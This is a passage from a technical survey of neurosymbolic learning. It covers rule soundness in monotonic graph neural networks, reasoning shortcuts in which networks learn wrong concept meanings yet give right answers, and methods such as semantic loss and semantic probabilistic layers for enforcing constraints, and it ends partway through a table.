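Ordinary training produces many negative weights, but some of a network's outputs may not depend on them. Morris and colleagues look for these outputs one channel at a time. A channel is one position in the nodes' vectors, and in the last layer each channel corresponds to a predicate.

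All the starting channels are safe. In later layers, a channel is safe if its row in each weight matrix contains no negative numbers and gives zero weight to every unsafe channel in the layer before. In their example, a layer takes four channels as input and produces three. Input 3 is unsafe, and the other inputs are safe. The weights on neighbours are all zero, so only the matrix A matters:

```
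            input 1   input 2   input 3   input 4
output 1        1         0         1         4
output 2        1         0         0         2
output 3       −8        −1         0        −2
```

Output 2 is safe because it uses only inputs 1 and 4, with positive weights. Output 1 also has no negative weights, but it is unsafe because it uses input 3. Output 3 does not use input 3, but it is unsafe because it has negative weights.

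If a predicate's channel is safe in the last layer, the predicate's score can never fall when facts are added, so the soundness test works for rules about that predicate. The definition of safe excludes some channels that can never fall either. For example, multiplying a channel that can only fall by a negative weight gives a result that can only rise. Morris and colleagues therefore also track whether each channel can rise or fall, which identifies a few more channels that the test can handle.

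### Unbounded channels

For other channels, they can prove that no sound rule exists. In the `haschild` network, for example, every rule for `haschild` without negation is unsound, however long its body. For any such rule, we can build a dataset in which the body holds. As we add more classmates for X, the body still holds, but the score eventually falls below 1.

In a two-layer network, the extra people can act through an intermediary. Link one new person to X, and link d further people to that person, all with the same properties y. Once d is large enough, the input to the final activation function for X in channel p is

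```
fixed part + d × (B₂ · ReLU(B₁ · y))[p]
```

where B₁ and B₂ are the weight matrices for the two kinds of link. If the number multiplied by d is negative, a large enough d will cancel any prediction. Morris and colleagues call such a channel unbounded. Finding one suitable combination of properties and links proves that the channel has no sound rule. They tried 1,000 random combinations for each network.

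### Accurate networks without sound rules

They applied these tests to relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), a popular type of GNN for knowledge graphs. To make some of the datasets easy, they applied known rules as simple as "S(X, Y) if R(X, Y)" to a knowledge graph and added the conclusions. On the easiest version, where most of the positive examples followed from such rules, the R-GCN was 99.66% accurate.

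Yet every output channel was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for the network, not even the rules used to generate the data. The same was true of the ordinary R-GCNs on every other dataset. But an accurate network can have sound rules. With negative weights set to zero, the same architecture reached 99.67% accuracy on the easiest dataset, and 98% of the rules used to generate the data were sound for it.

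The price was much higher on data that also contained rules with negation, such as "T(X, Y) if R(X, Y) and not S(Y, Z)". A monotonic network can't represent this rule, because it can't withdraw T when someone adds S. Morris and colleagues tried a compromise in which they set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, until more than a chosen share of the output channels could never fall:

| Training | Accuracy | Channels that never fall | Generating rules without negation that are sound |
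|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share above 0% | 79.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Share above 25% | 71.1% | 27% | 8% |
| Share above 50% | 69.6% | 55% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 100% | 52% |

The compromise looks poor here. The first step lowered accuracy by almost ten points and made some rules sound, but none of these were generating rules.

The R-GCNs have no sound rules, but their high accuracy suggests that they usually followed the generating rules on ordinary data. A rule is sound only if the network follows it on every possible dataset, and a counterexample may need hundreds of identical people attached to X in a way that never occurs in real data. Still, nobody can use the generating rules to guarantee a prediction. Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work, and a definition limited to realistic datasets would be a natural candidate.

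The proof also applies only to networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours, so it doesn't cover the many R-GCNs that average them.

### Networks that take a mean

If a network averages the values of a node's neighbours, removing its negative weights isn't enough to make it monotonic, because a new neighbour with a low value lowers the average. In 2025, Morris and Horrocks found that very few rules without negation can be sound for such networks.

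Suppose this rule is sound for a mean network without negative weights:

```
hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
```

Suppose X has one child who has a child, and we add more and more children who have none. The rule still applies, so the network must keep predicting `hasgrandchild(X)`. But the average over X's children approaches the value for a childless child, so the network must make the same prediction when X's only child is childless. This means that "hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U)" is also sound. In general, any condition in a sound rule of this kind is redundant unless it concerns X's own properties or whether X has any neighbour of a given type.

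To explain other predictions, Morris and Horrocks use longer rules that describe everything within the network's reach, including how many neighbours each node has. Fixing that number prevents dilution. On LUBM, an artificial university database, these rules averaged 25 conditions. Short rules were enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

Some of the short rules were sensible, such as "anyone who is a research assistant is a graduate student", but others were not. One network had learned that everything is a publication. Publications in this database have no incoming links, so the network had to recognise them without any evidence from neighbours. With negative weights, it could have used a node's links as evidence that the node wasn't a publication, but it was restricted to non-negative weights. On LUBM, this restriction reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5%.

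### Networks that score pairs

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* extends the soundness test to systems that predict facts about two people by applying a scoring function to their GNN vectors. The scoring function must also be monotonic, meaning that raising a number in either vector never lowers the score. RESCAL multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and adds up the weighted products, and it is monotonic if its weights are non-negative. Functions based on the distance between vectors, such as TransE and RotatE, cannot be monotonic because raising a number can move the vectors apart, which lowers the score.

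If the GNN takes a maximum over neighbours, the paper shows that the whole system is equivalent to a finite set of Datalog rules. In each of these rules, the conditions on X and the conditions on Y share no variables. The grandparent rule can therefore be sound only if a more general rule is sound too, such as

```
grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(V, Y)
```

This is the faulty candidate from the introduction, so if the grandparent rule is sound for such a monotonic system, the system must also wrongly predict facts such as `grandparent(abe, mia)` in the two-family example.

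The table compares the accuracy of three types of network with unrestricted and non-negative weights. WN-hier and WN-sym contain conclusions from simple rules. The next three datasets are standard benchmarks, and the last two also contain conclusions from rules with negation.

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Maximum, with RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.9 → 98.8 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 92.7 → 88.6 |
| WN-sym | 99.0 → 100 | 99.4 → 100 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
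| WN18RRv1 | 94.0 → 95.2 | 93.7 → 95.5 | 91.5 → 95.8 |
| FB237v1 | 68.4 → 75.0 | 68.7 → 71.8 | 58.8 → 91.0 |
| NELLv1 | 60.4 → 91.9 | 75.2 → 93.4 | 58.9 → 70.6 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 89.0 → 66.9 | 86.2 → 71.6 | – |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 83.3 → 62.7 | – | 78.0 → 73.2 |

On the standard benchmarks, the restriction raised accuracy in every case, though some of the largest gains may come partly from a better threshold. On FB237v1, the unrestricted RESCAL system ranked validation facts much better than the restricted one, but at the chosen threshold it accepted too many false facts in the test set. Even so, these results give little reason to expect a large accuracy loss on tasks where negation isn't important.

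### Sound rules that are false

The number of sound rules is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because a network that predicts every fact makes every rule sound. One system in the scoring-function experiments used NAM, a small neural network, as its scoring function. On NELLv1, it predicted almost every fact, so 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound for it. It found all the true facts in the test set, but its overall accuracy was only 53%.

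A system's design can also make it follow false rules. DistMult, a simpler relative of RESCAL, multiplies only the numbers in matching positions, so it gives `grandparent(abe, bart)` and `grandparent(bart, abe)` the same score. If a rule about grandparents is sound, the same rule with X and Y swapped in its head is therefore also sound, and one of the two will usually be false.

As the introduction noted, a false rule can still warn a developer about a network's mistakes. "Everything is a publication" is easy to recognise as false, but other errors are subtler. One of the top rules for MMDRUM on the Family dataset is "son(X, Y) if brother(X, Z) and daughter(Z, Y)", which holds in most families but fails for half-brothers. Soundness guarantees that the model will make this mistake, but a person has to know about half-brothers to recognise it.

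### Predictions that no known rule covers

Sound rules explain only the predictions they derive. In most of these experiments, the researchers searched only for rules with one or two conditions, so a prediction that needed three facts would have no explanation even if a sound rule for it existed.

The theorems guarantee complete sets of rules for some monotonic networks, but these sets can be too large to check, with individual rules too long to read. For example, the scoring-function experiments on WN18RRv1 used nine relations and vectors of 50 numbers. With those values, the bound for a two-layer network allows a rule to mention up to 405,000 things two steps away from X.

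Incomplete rules also can't explain why a network did not predict something. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to an applicant with debts. The bank may have a sound rule that approves anyone with a steady income and no debts, but this doesn't mean that the debts caused the refusal. The network may approve other people with debts under rules that the bank hasn't found. Wang and colleagues' method for a single dataset doesn't solve this problem, even though its rules derive every prediction on that dataset. If the applicant's circumstances change, the network might approve the loan for a reason that those rules don't cover.

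## When learned symbols do not mean what their names say

A model with built-in rules, such as a DeepProbLog program, follows those rules by design, but it can still go wrong earlier, when its network predicts which facts hold. If the training labels cover only the final answers, the network may learn the wrong meaning for a predicate while the model still gets every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. ∂ILP learned one when it read every digit n as 9 − n, as described earlier.

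### Pedestrians encoded as red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a self-driving car that has one rule:

```
stop if red_light or pedestrian
```

Suppose a network predicts `red_light` and `pedestrian` from a dashcam image, and the training labels show only whether the car should stop. If the network predicts `red_light` whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never predicts `pedestrian`, the stopping decision is still correct every time. More training data would not expose the error, even if it covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

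The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may cross a red light but must stop for pedestrians. Its rules ignore `red_light`, and the network never sets `pedestrian` to true, so the ambulance drives on when people are in the road.

Marra and colleagues' workshop paper gives an even simpler case. A network reads three images of digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third, x + y = z. The network can satisfy this by labeling every image 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such trivial solutions from those where the network learns a different set of meanings, as in the car example.

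### Counting the relabellings

Let g be the true concepts in an input, and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from them. A relabelling α replaces the true concepts with the ones the network reports. Nobody can detect it from the answers if

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every combination g in the training data
```

The number of shortcuts is the number of relabellings that pass this test, minus one for the correct reading.

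In the XOR task, the input is two images, each showing 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the digits differ. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) give "same", while (0,1) and (1,0) give "different". A network that processes both images together can report each pair correctly or swap it for the other pair with the same label, without changing the answer. With two options for each of the four pairs, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible relabellings, of which 15 are shortcuts.

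If one network reads each image separately, it can label the digits in only four ways: correctly, swapped, all as 0 or all as 1. The last two fail because they make every pair "same". Swapping the digits is therefore the only shortcut.

The number of relabellings grows quickly when many combinations share an answer. Suppose the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and a flexible network can relabel each of them as any of the seven, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 relabellings.

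The labels matter as much as the rules. Suppose one network reads digits from 0 to 9, and all pairs appear in training. If the labels give the sum, two images of the digit d must sum to 2d, so the network has to read d correctly and ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts. If the labels show only whether the sum is odd, the network can replace each digit with any of the five digits of the same parity, or replace every digit with one of the opposite parity. That allows 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 relabellings.

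The same method applies to x + y = z. Because 0 + 0 = 0, the network must read 0 as 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, it must read 2 as twice its reading of 1, and so on up to 9, which it must read as nine times its reading of 1. That product must be a single digit, so the network can read 1 only as 0 or 1. The only solutions are the correct reading and reading every digit as 0, and one image labelled 1 would rule out the second. If no digit above 4 appeared in training, doubling every digit would also be a solution.

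### When the answers determine the concepts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove when training is guaranteed to find the intended concepts. For a model with fixed rules, the count of shortcuts must be zero and the model must fit the labels perfectly. The image must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The model must also become less certain of its answer when it divides probability between concepts that imply different answers, as DeepProbLog does.

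The theorem assumes unlimited data. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2023 result for finite data, which applies to networks that read each input separately. It requires that when every input shows the same concept, the answer identifies that concept. XOR fails this condition because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. Addition meets it, so with two digits, the error in reading them is at most a constant times the square root of the error in the answers.

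Checking a task for shortcuts is hard in general. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that counting them is #P-complete, as hard as the counting problem behind exact probabilistic inference. In practice, their solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, because it stopped after 10,000 solutions. These are six of the results:

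| Benchmark | Network outputs | Shortcuts if concepts can repeat | Shortcuts if each concept is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

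MNIST-Half uses the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One shortcut is to misread 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which still gives the correct totals because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Requiring a different reading for each digit rules out this shortcut, since it reads both 2 and 4 as 3. For the last three benchmarks, the researchers used only a few artificial examples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

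### Right answers from swapped digits

Training can find a shortcut about as often as it finds the intended meanings. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network 20 times on XOR with handwritten digits and measured its digit readings as well as its answers. The network learned to give the right answers in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. In the other nine, it read the digits correctly.

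The networks were also confident in the swapped readings. Ideally, a model given only the information that two digits differ would give (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of 0.5 each. These networks could not, because they predicted the two digits independently.

Let p be the probability that the first digit is 1, and q the probability that the second is 1. To be certain that the digits differ, the model must give no probability to (1,1) or (0,0):

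```
p · q = 0    and    (1 − p) · (1 − q) = 0
```

The only solutions are p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1. A model that gives the answer probability 1 must therefore also give one label probability 1 for each digit, even if the two labels are swapped. Setting both p and q to 0.5 would reflect the uncertainty about each digit, but "same" and "different" would then each have a probability of 0.5.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that a model with independent concepts can represent this kind of uncertainty only in extremely rare cases. They also trained a network that assigns a probability to each of the four pairs of digits. When trained with a loss that favours spreading probability over every pair consistent with the label, the network answered correctly and gave each of the two possible readings a probability of 0.5.

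Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of neurosymbolic AI. Markov logic and Relational Neural Machines let concepts depend on each other directly. In DeepProbLog, concepts can depend on a shared uncertain fact, like the one for a damaged page of birth records. For XOR, a designer could add an uncertain fact `swapped` with probability 0.5, and a rule that exchanges 0 and 1 in both images when `swapped` is true. The program would then assign probability 1 to the answer while leaving the digits uncertain.

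Both sides accept the mathematics. Van Krieken and colleagues also say that extra facts can remove the limit, but they note that shared benchmarks come with fixed programs that nobody extends with such facts. Their result therefore applies to much of current practice, though not to the whole field. Removing the independence assumption isn't enough either. Training tends to make models certain even when they can represent uncertainty, so the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues needed a special loss.

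### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the XOR task with a shared digit reader, labelling one digit rules out the swap. A more flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misclassify others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. Pretrained vision-language models can supply labels with less human effort, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

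Prototype-based methods need fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a model that compares each image with a few labelled examples of every concept. If images of the same concept form clusters, this comparison greatly reduces the number of shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit in a similar way.

Training on several tasks can also help, if each task rules out wrong readings that the others allow. Marconato and colleagues consider a network trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding labels for which digit is larger excludes that reading but allows 1, 4, 3 and 6. Adding labels for the product instead still allows the network to swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, since this changes neither the sums nor the products. The researchers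 are therefore mistaken in saying that product labels leave only the correct reading. Labels for the sum, the product and the larger digit together exclude every wrong reading.

Another approach is to require the model to reconstruct each image from its concepts. This works against "everything is 0", because the model cannot reconstruct ten different digits from a single concept, but not against swapped digits, which preserve all the information needed for reconstruction. Reconstruction is also difficult in driving scenes, because the model has to separate a pedestrian from the background.

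Marconato and colleagues summarise how well the remedies have worked in experiments. "Yes" means the remedy prevented all shortcuts, and a dash means nobody has evaluated it.

| Remedy | Digit addition tasks | Kandinsky | CLEVR scenes | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Several tasks | yes | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | yes | – | – | – |
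| Spreading predictions over all concepts | – | – | – | no |

The successes with reconstruction may not extend far, since *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that reconstruction fails on harder benchmarks. In the driving task, even concept labels did not remove every shortcut. This may be because the driving task has more outputs whose meanings need fixing. Takemura and colleagues' repair method, which fixes the meaning of one network output at a time, had to fix all 21 on the driving benchmark but only one or two on the digit tasks.

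When a shortcut can't be removed, an ensemble's uncertainty can show users which concepts it affects. A 2024 method called bears trains several networks to give the right answers while encouraging their concept predictions to differ. In the driving task, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while both recognise green lights. Their averaged predictions are uncertain about red lights and pedestrians but confident about green lights. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice.

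For XOR, comparing even ordinary training runs would often reveal the problem. If each run has an 11 in 20 chance of learning the swap, five independent runs will all agree only about 7% of the time. On other tasks, training may favour one shortcut, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the concepts are right.

An ensemble can also help people choose which concepts to label, by showing where its networks disagree most. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing by a single model's uncertainty. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which two labels are enough to identify four digits. Four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model is given only that the first and last digits add up to 3, that the middle two also add up to 3, and that all four differ. Eight assignments of digits to images satisfy these constraints. Asking a person to label the first image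 leaves two possible assignments, and asking about the second leaves one.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses general knowledge about how concepts relate to make some shortcuts less probable, without labelling any concepts.

All these remedies become weaker when the model also learns its rules. Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd when no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can learn to report 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, then subtract the second number from the first. This is right for every training pair but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. In their experiments, the usual remedies often failed to recover the intended concepts and rules. Accurate concepts don't guarantee the right rule, which is a concern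 for concept bottleneck models, including relational ones, that learn their rules.

### Proofs that mislead their readers

When the car with the shortcut stops for a pedestrian, it explains "stop, because `red_light` holds". This explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation, because the program derived "stop" from that fact. But a passenger will take it to mean there is a red light, which is false.

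Correcting a model through its explanations can even make it worse. If the passenger sees no red light and sets `red_light` to false, nothing in the program supports stopping any more, and the car drives on. The passenger would also have to notice that `pedestrian` is missing and set it to true.

Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer can prove that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` holds, and the proof will be correct even if the network never reports a pedestrian. Checking a symbol's meaning requires labeled images. In the car's case, a few pictures of pedestrians at green lights would reveal the error.

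### Whether relational structure helps

In relational data, each fact can take part in many answers, which might make wrong meanings easier to detect. Suppose a network reads `parent` from photographs of Abe, Homer, Bart and Lisa, and the training labels cover only `grandparent`, for all 16 ordered pairs. Only four of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of parent facts give the right labels. All four contain the three true facts, and they differ only in whether they also include `parent(abe, bart)` and `parent(abe, lisa)`. A network that fits the labels could therefore learn that Abe is a parent of his grandchildren, but it couldn't learn the relation in reverse.

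A longer family tree rules out some of the remaining errors. If Bart has a daughter, Zoe, the false fact `parent(abe, bart)` would make Abe her grandparent, which contradicts the labels. But the false fact `parent(abe, zoe)` would not contradict them, because Zoe has no children.

Additional relations don't help if the rules treat two predicates alike. Suppose the network predicts `father` and `mother`, and the rules count either one as a parent. Swapping the two predicates then leaves every `grandparent` answer unchanged, however large the family. Labels for `grandfather` would distinguish them, and DeepGraphLog learned `father` and `mother` from such labels together with recorded parents and sexes.

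The theory supports a limited version of the claim. Takemura and colleagues point out that adding a constraint can remove valid readings but never create new ones. They also show that linking all the concepts is not enough to rule out unintended readings. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the image before it, with 0 following 2. The constraints connect all three images, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy them. Symmetry explains this case but is harder to use as a general test. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that the published definition gives wrong and unstable numbers on real benchmarks with varied concepts.

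There is little direct evidence about shortcuts from relational data. The eight benchmarks that Takemura and colleagues tested use images with a fixed list of concepts, and none is a relational database. Marconato and colleagues infer that shortcuts also affect rules with variables, because these include rules without variables as a special case. This shows that shortcuts can occur in relational models, but not how common they are. Relational structure narrows the possibilities in small examples like the family, but nobody has tested whether it does so in real databases.

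## Imposing domain constraints

A constraint can exclude outputs that must be wrong, even when it doesn't determine what a learned symbol means. For example, nobody has two biological fathers, and a route through a city has no gaps. Ordinary networks often break such rules because they predict each output separately. Penalizing violations during training makes them less common, and a special output layer can make them impossible. A designer can also pass the network's scores to a solver, which can enforce new constraints without retraining.

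### Rules as arithmetic

Logic Tensor Networks, introduced in 2016, use fuzzy logic to turn rules with variables into arithmetic on truth values between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the truth values of facts, and training pushes the truth value of each rule towards 1. The rules are soft constraints, because training penalizes violations but does not prevent them.

The designer has to choose the arithmetic. Suppose the rule is that two people cannot be each other's parent. The penalty for a pair is then the truth value of "`parent(X, Y)` and `parent(Y, X)`". If a and b are the values of the two facts, two standard versions of "and" are

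```
product:       a × b
Łukasiewicz:   max(0, a + b − 1)
```

They give different penalties and different gradients, which determine how hard training pushes each value down:

| Values a and b | Product | Its gradients | Łukasiewicz | Its gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.30 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The product pushes harder on the less plausible fact, which is usually the false one. The Łukasiewicz version pushes equally on both, and stops once their truth values add up to 1 or less.

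"For all" also has to be translated into a penalty. One option is to average the penalty over all pairs of people, but a thousand people form 499,500 pairs, so one blatant violation has almost no effect. Another is to count only the worst pair, but then each training step corrects only that pair.

In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" can be too lenient because it adds the two values, up to a maximum of 1. De Smet and De Raedt give the example of a rule that anyone who is happy has a coffee or a publication. A value of 0.5 for each satisfies the rule completely. Similarly, a network could satisfy "Bart's father is Homer or Ned" by giving each a value of 0.5, without favoring either.

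The way a designer writes a formula can even remove the training signal. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. The first always had the value 1, and the second differed from 1 by less than 0.01, so the network could learn nothing from either.

### Semantic loss

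Xu and colleagues proposed a penalty that depends only on what a constraint means. Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities and computes the probability that they satisfy the constraint:

```
loss = −log  Σ   Π  ( p_i if output i is true in y, otherwise 1 − p_i )
            y valid  i
```

The sum is a weighted model count, which DeepProbLog also computes for a query. Logically equivalent formulas have the same valid outputs, so they have the same loss.

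Suppose a network gives three men probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being Bart's father, and the constraint is that exactly one of them is:

```
only Homer     0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
only Ned       0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
only Barney    0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024
                         total = 0.582
loss = −log 0.582 = 0.541
```

The gradient raises Homer's probability and lowers the other two. This requires no label, so a network can also learn from unlabelled examples. In the 2017 experiments, adding semantic loss on unlabelled images raised the MNIST accuracy of a network with only 100 labelled digits from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the loss made no real difference. However, the constraint doesn't specify which man is the father, so if it is Ned, the loss makes this prediction worse.

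A low training loss doesn't prevent the network from violating constraints later, because nothing checks its output for a new family once training ends. If the network scores Homer at 0.6 and Ned at 0.55 as Bart's father, a system that accepts every fact above 0.5 will give Bart two fathers.

An output can break the constraint even when its loss is close to zero. Suppose a clinic never prescribes ten particular drugs all together, and a network gives each drug a probability of 0.6. The probability of all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the constraint holds with probability 0.994 and the loss is only 0.006. But a system that selects every drug with a probability above 0.5 selects all ten.

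On harder constraints, semantic loss helped a lot but left many violations. The share of valid paths through a small grid rose from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of valid preference rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

A semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) replaces the last layer of a network and gives every invalid output a probability of zero. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define it as

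```
P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)
```

Here q is a distribution over outputs, which the network controls, and c is 1 if the output satisfies the constraint and 0 if not. Dividing by Z, the sum of q · c over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three candidates in the semantic loss example, Z is 0.582, the total calculated there. Homer's probability becomes 0.504 / 0.582 = 0.866, Ned's 0.093 and Barney's 0.041. Any output with two fathers has probability 0, whatever q the network produces.

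Unlike standard semantic loss, the layer doesn't have to treat outputs as independent, so q can also learn which outputs tend to occur together. Both q and c are circuits, and if their structures are compatible, computing a probability takes time proportional to at most the product of their sizes. As in DeepProbLog, compiling the constraint takes the most computation.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the path and ranking experiments and added a harder task, finding the cheapest route across maps from the game Warcraft II. Each cell gives the percentage of valid outputs, then the percentage that were completely right:

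| Method | Grid paths | Rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7.0 / 5.6 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 56.9 / 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 / 28.5 | 69.8 / 15.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 |
| Semantic loss with an entropy term | 91.6 / 30.1 | 96.0 / 18.2 | – |
| SPL | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 20.8 | 100 / 78.2 |

SPL was the most accurate method on all three tasks by this measure. On Warcraft, SPL got slightly fewer individual map squares right than the plain network, 96.3% against 97.7%. When SPL misses the lowest-weight route, it still returns a complete route, usually with a similar total weight. The plain network may return most of the right route with a gap.

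### Correcting outputs one at a time

CCN+, a layer from 2024, enforces constraints by adjusting the network's outputs in a fixed order. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes its two phases. Before training, the compile phase works backwards through the order, removing one output at a time from the rules while keeping what they imply about the remaining outputs. The apply phase then works forwards, adjusting each output to satisfy the rules that link it to earlier ones.

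Suppose a network scores three facts about Homer and Bart: `father` 0.8, `ancestor` 0.3 and `parent` 0.4. The rules are that fathers are parents and parents are ancestors. Removing `parent` from these rules leaves the implied rule that fathers are ancestors. If the layer adjusts the scores in the order `father`, `ancestor`, `parent`, it keeps `father` at 0.8, raises `ancestor` to 0.8 to satisfy the implied rule, and then raises `parent` to 0.8. Without the implied rule, `ancestor` would have stayed at 0.3, and no value of `parent` could have satisfied both original rules.

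The order can change the answer. If `ancestor` comes first, then `parent` and `father`, the layer keeps `ancestor` at 0.3 and lowers the other two to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, all three facts pass under the first order and fail under this one. Both results satisfy the rules, so the guarantee doesn't determine which is right.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the compile phase. If ten rules can force an output to be true and ten others can force it to be false, removing that output can create up to 100 new rules. Applying the finished layer requires only one pass through the outputs.

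Training also uses the layer. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), which introduced the layer's predecessor, CCN, pairs it with a loss through which the network learns when to rely on a rule. The network can then use the rule about fathers to predict `parent` when `father` is easier to recognise.

The accuracy evidence here concerns C-HMCNN, the earlier method for class hierarchies that CCN extends. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with SPL on 12 hierarchical classification tasks. Both methods always gave valid outputs, but SPL got significantly more examples completely right on 11 of the tasks. In classifying microscopic algae, for example, SPL got 58.7% completely right and C-HMCNN got 48.2%. The comparison doesn't test the more general rules that CCN+ accepts.

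### Compiled ontologies

Many fields have already written down constraints as ontologies, which define the concepts in a domain and the relations allowed between them. Most modern ontologies are based on description logic, a family of languages. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) turns such an ontology into a circuit that semantic loss or SPL can use.

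In an example music ontology, artists and record labels are separate kinds of thing, and only artists can influence each other or sign to labels. A program that reads about the band Fugazi, its label Dischord Records and The Smiths might wrongly conclude that Dischord influenced The Smiths. The circuit takes a description of two things and the relations between them, and outputs 1 if the ontology allows the combination and 0 if it doesn't. Compilation starts with a formula that allows too many combinations and refines it until only the permitted ones remain.

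The number of clauses in that formula grew exponentially with the size of the ontology. The compilation tests used at most 25 concepts and 25 relations, with a ten-minute limit per ontology. Ontologies in medicine and chemistry can have many thousands of concepts.

For the accuracy tests, Lazzari and colleagues generated an ontology with ten concepts and five relations, along with artificial data. The models had to classify two things and identify every relation between them. These are the results on one of the four datasets:

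| Method | Valid outputs | Completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.8% | 5.1% |
| Semantic loss (weakest penalty) | 97.9% | 31.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 50.0% |

Almost every valid output from the plain network was correct. Semantic loss made nearly all outputs valid but barely increased the number of correct ones, so it mostly replaced invalid answers with valid but wrong ones. DeepProbLog's low accuracy may be partly due to the difficulty of translating an ontology into its language.

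On two of the other datasets, the plain network's outputs were reportedly correct more often than they were valid (in one case, 16.4% were correct and 13.3% were valid). This is impossible if the correct answers obey the ontology, so those figures need checking.

When the researchers supplied the type of each thing and had the model predict only the relations, semantic loss stopped helping. On the dataset in the table, about 79% of outputs were valid with or without it, while SPL remained at 100%.

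### One rule, many linked predictions

This circuit checks one pair of things at a time. A model could therefore classify Dischord as a label when paired with Fugazi and as an artist when paired with The Smiths, and both outputs would count as valid. To prevent this, a system has to predict the two pairs together.

Rules with variables create such links throughout a database. Consider the rule that a full sibling of your full sibling is also yours:

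```
fullsibling(X, Z) if fullsibling(X, Y) and fullsibling(Y, Z)
```

Suppose Bart and Lisa have a baby sister, Maggie, and a network scores Bart–Lisa at 0.9, Lisa–Maggie at 0.8 and Bart–Maggie at 0.3. Accepting every pair above 0.5 breaks the rule. Five combinations are valid:

| Full siblings | Calculation | Probability before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |
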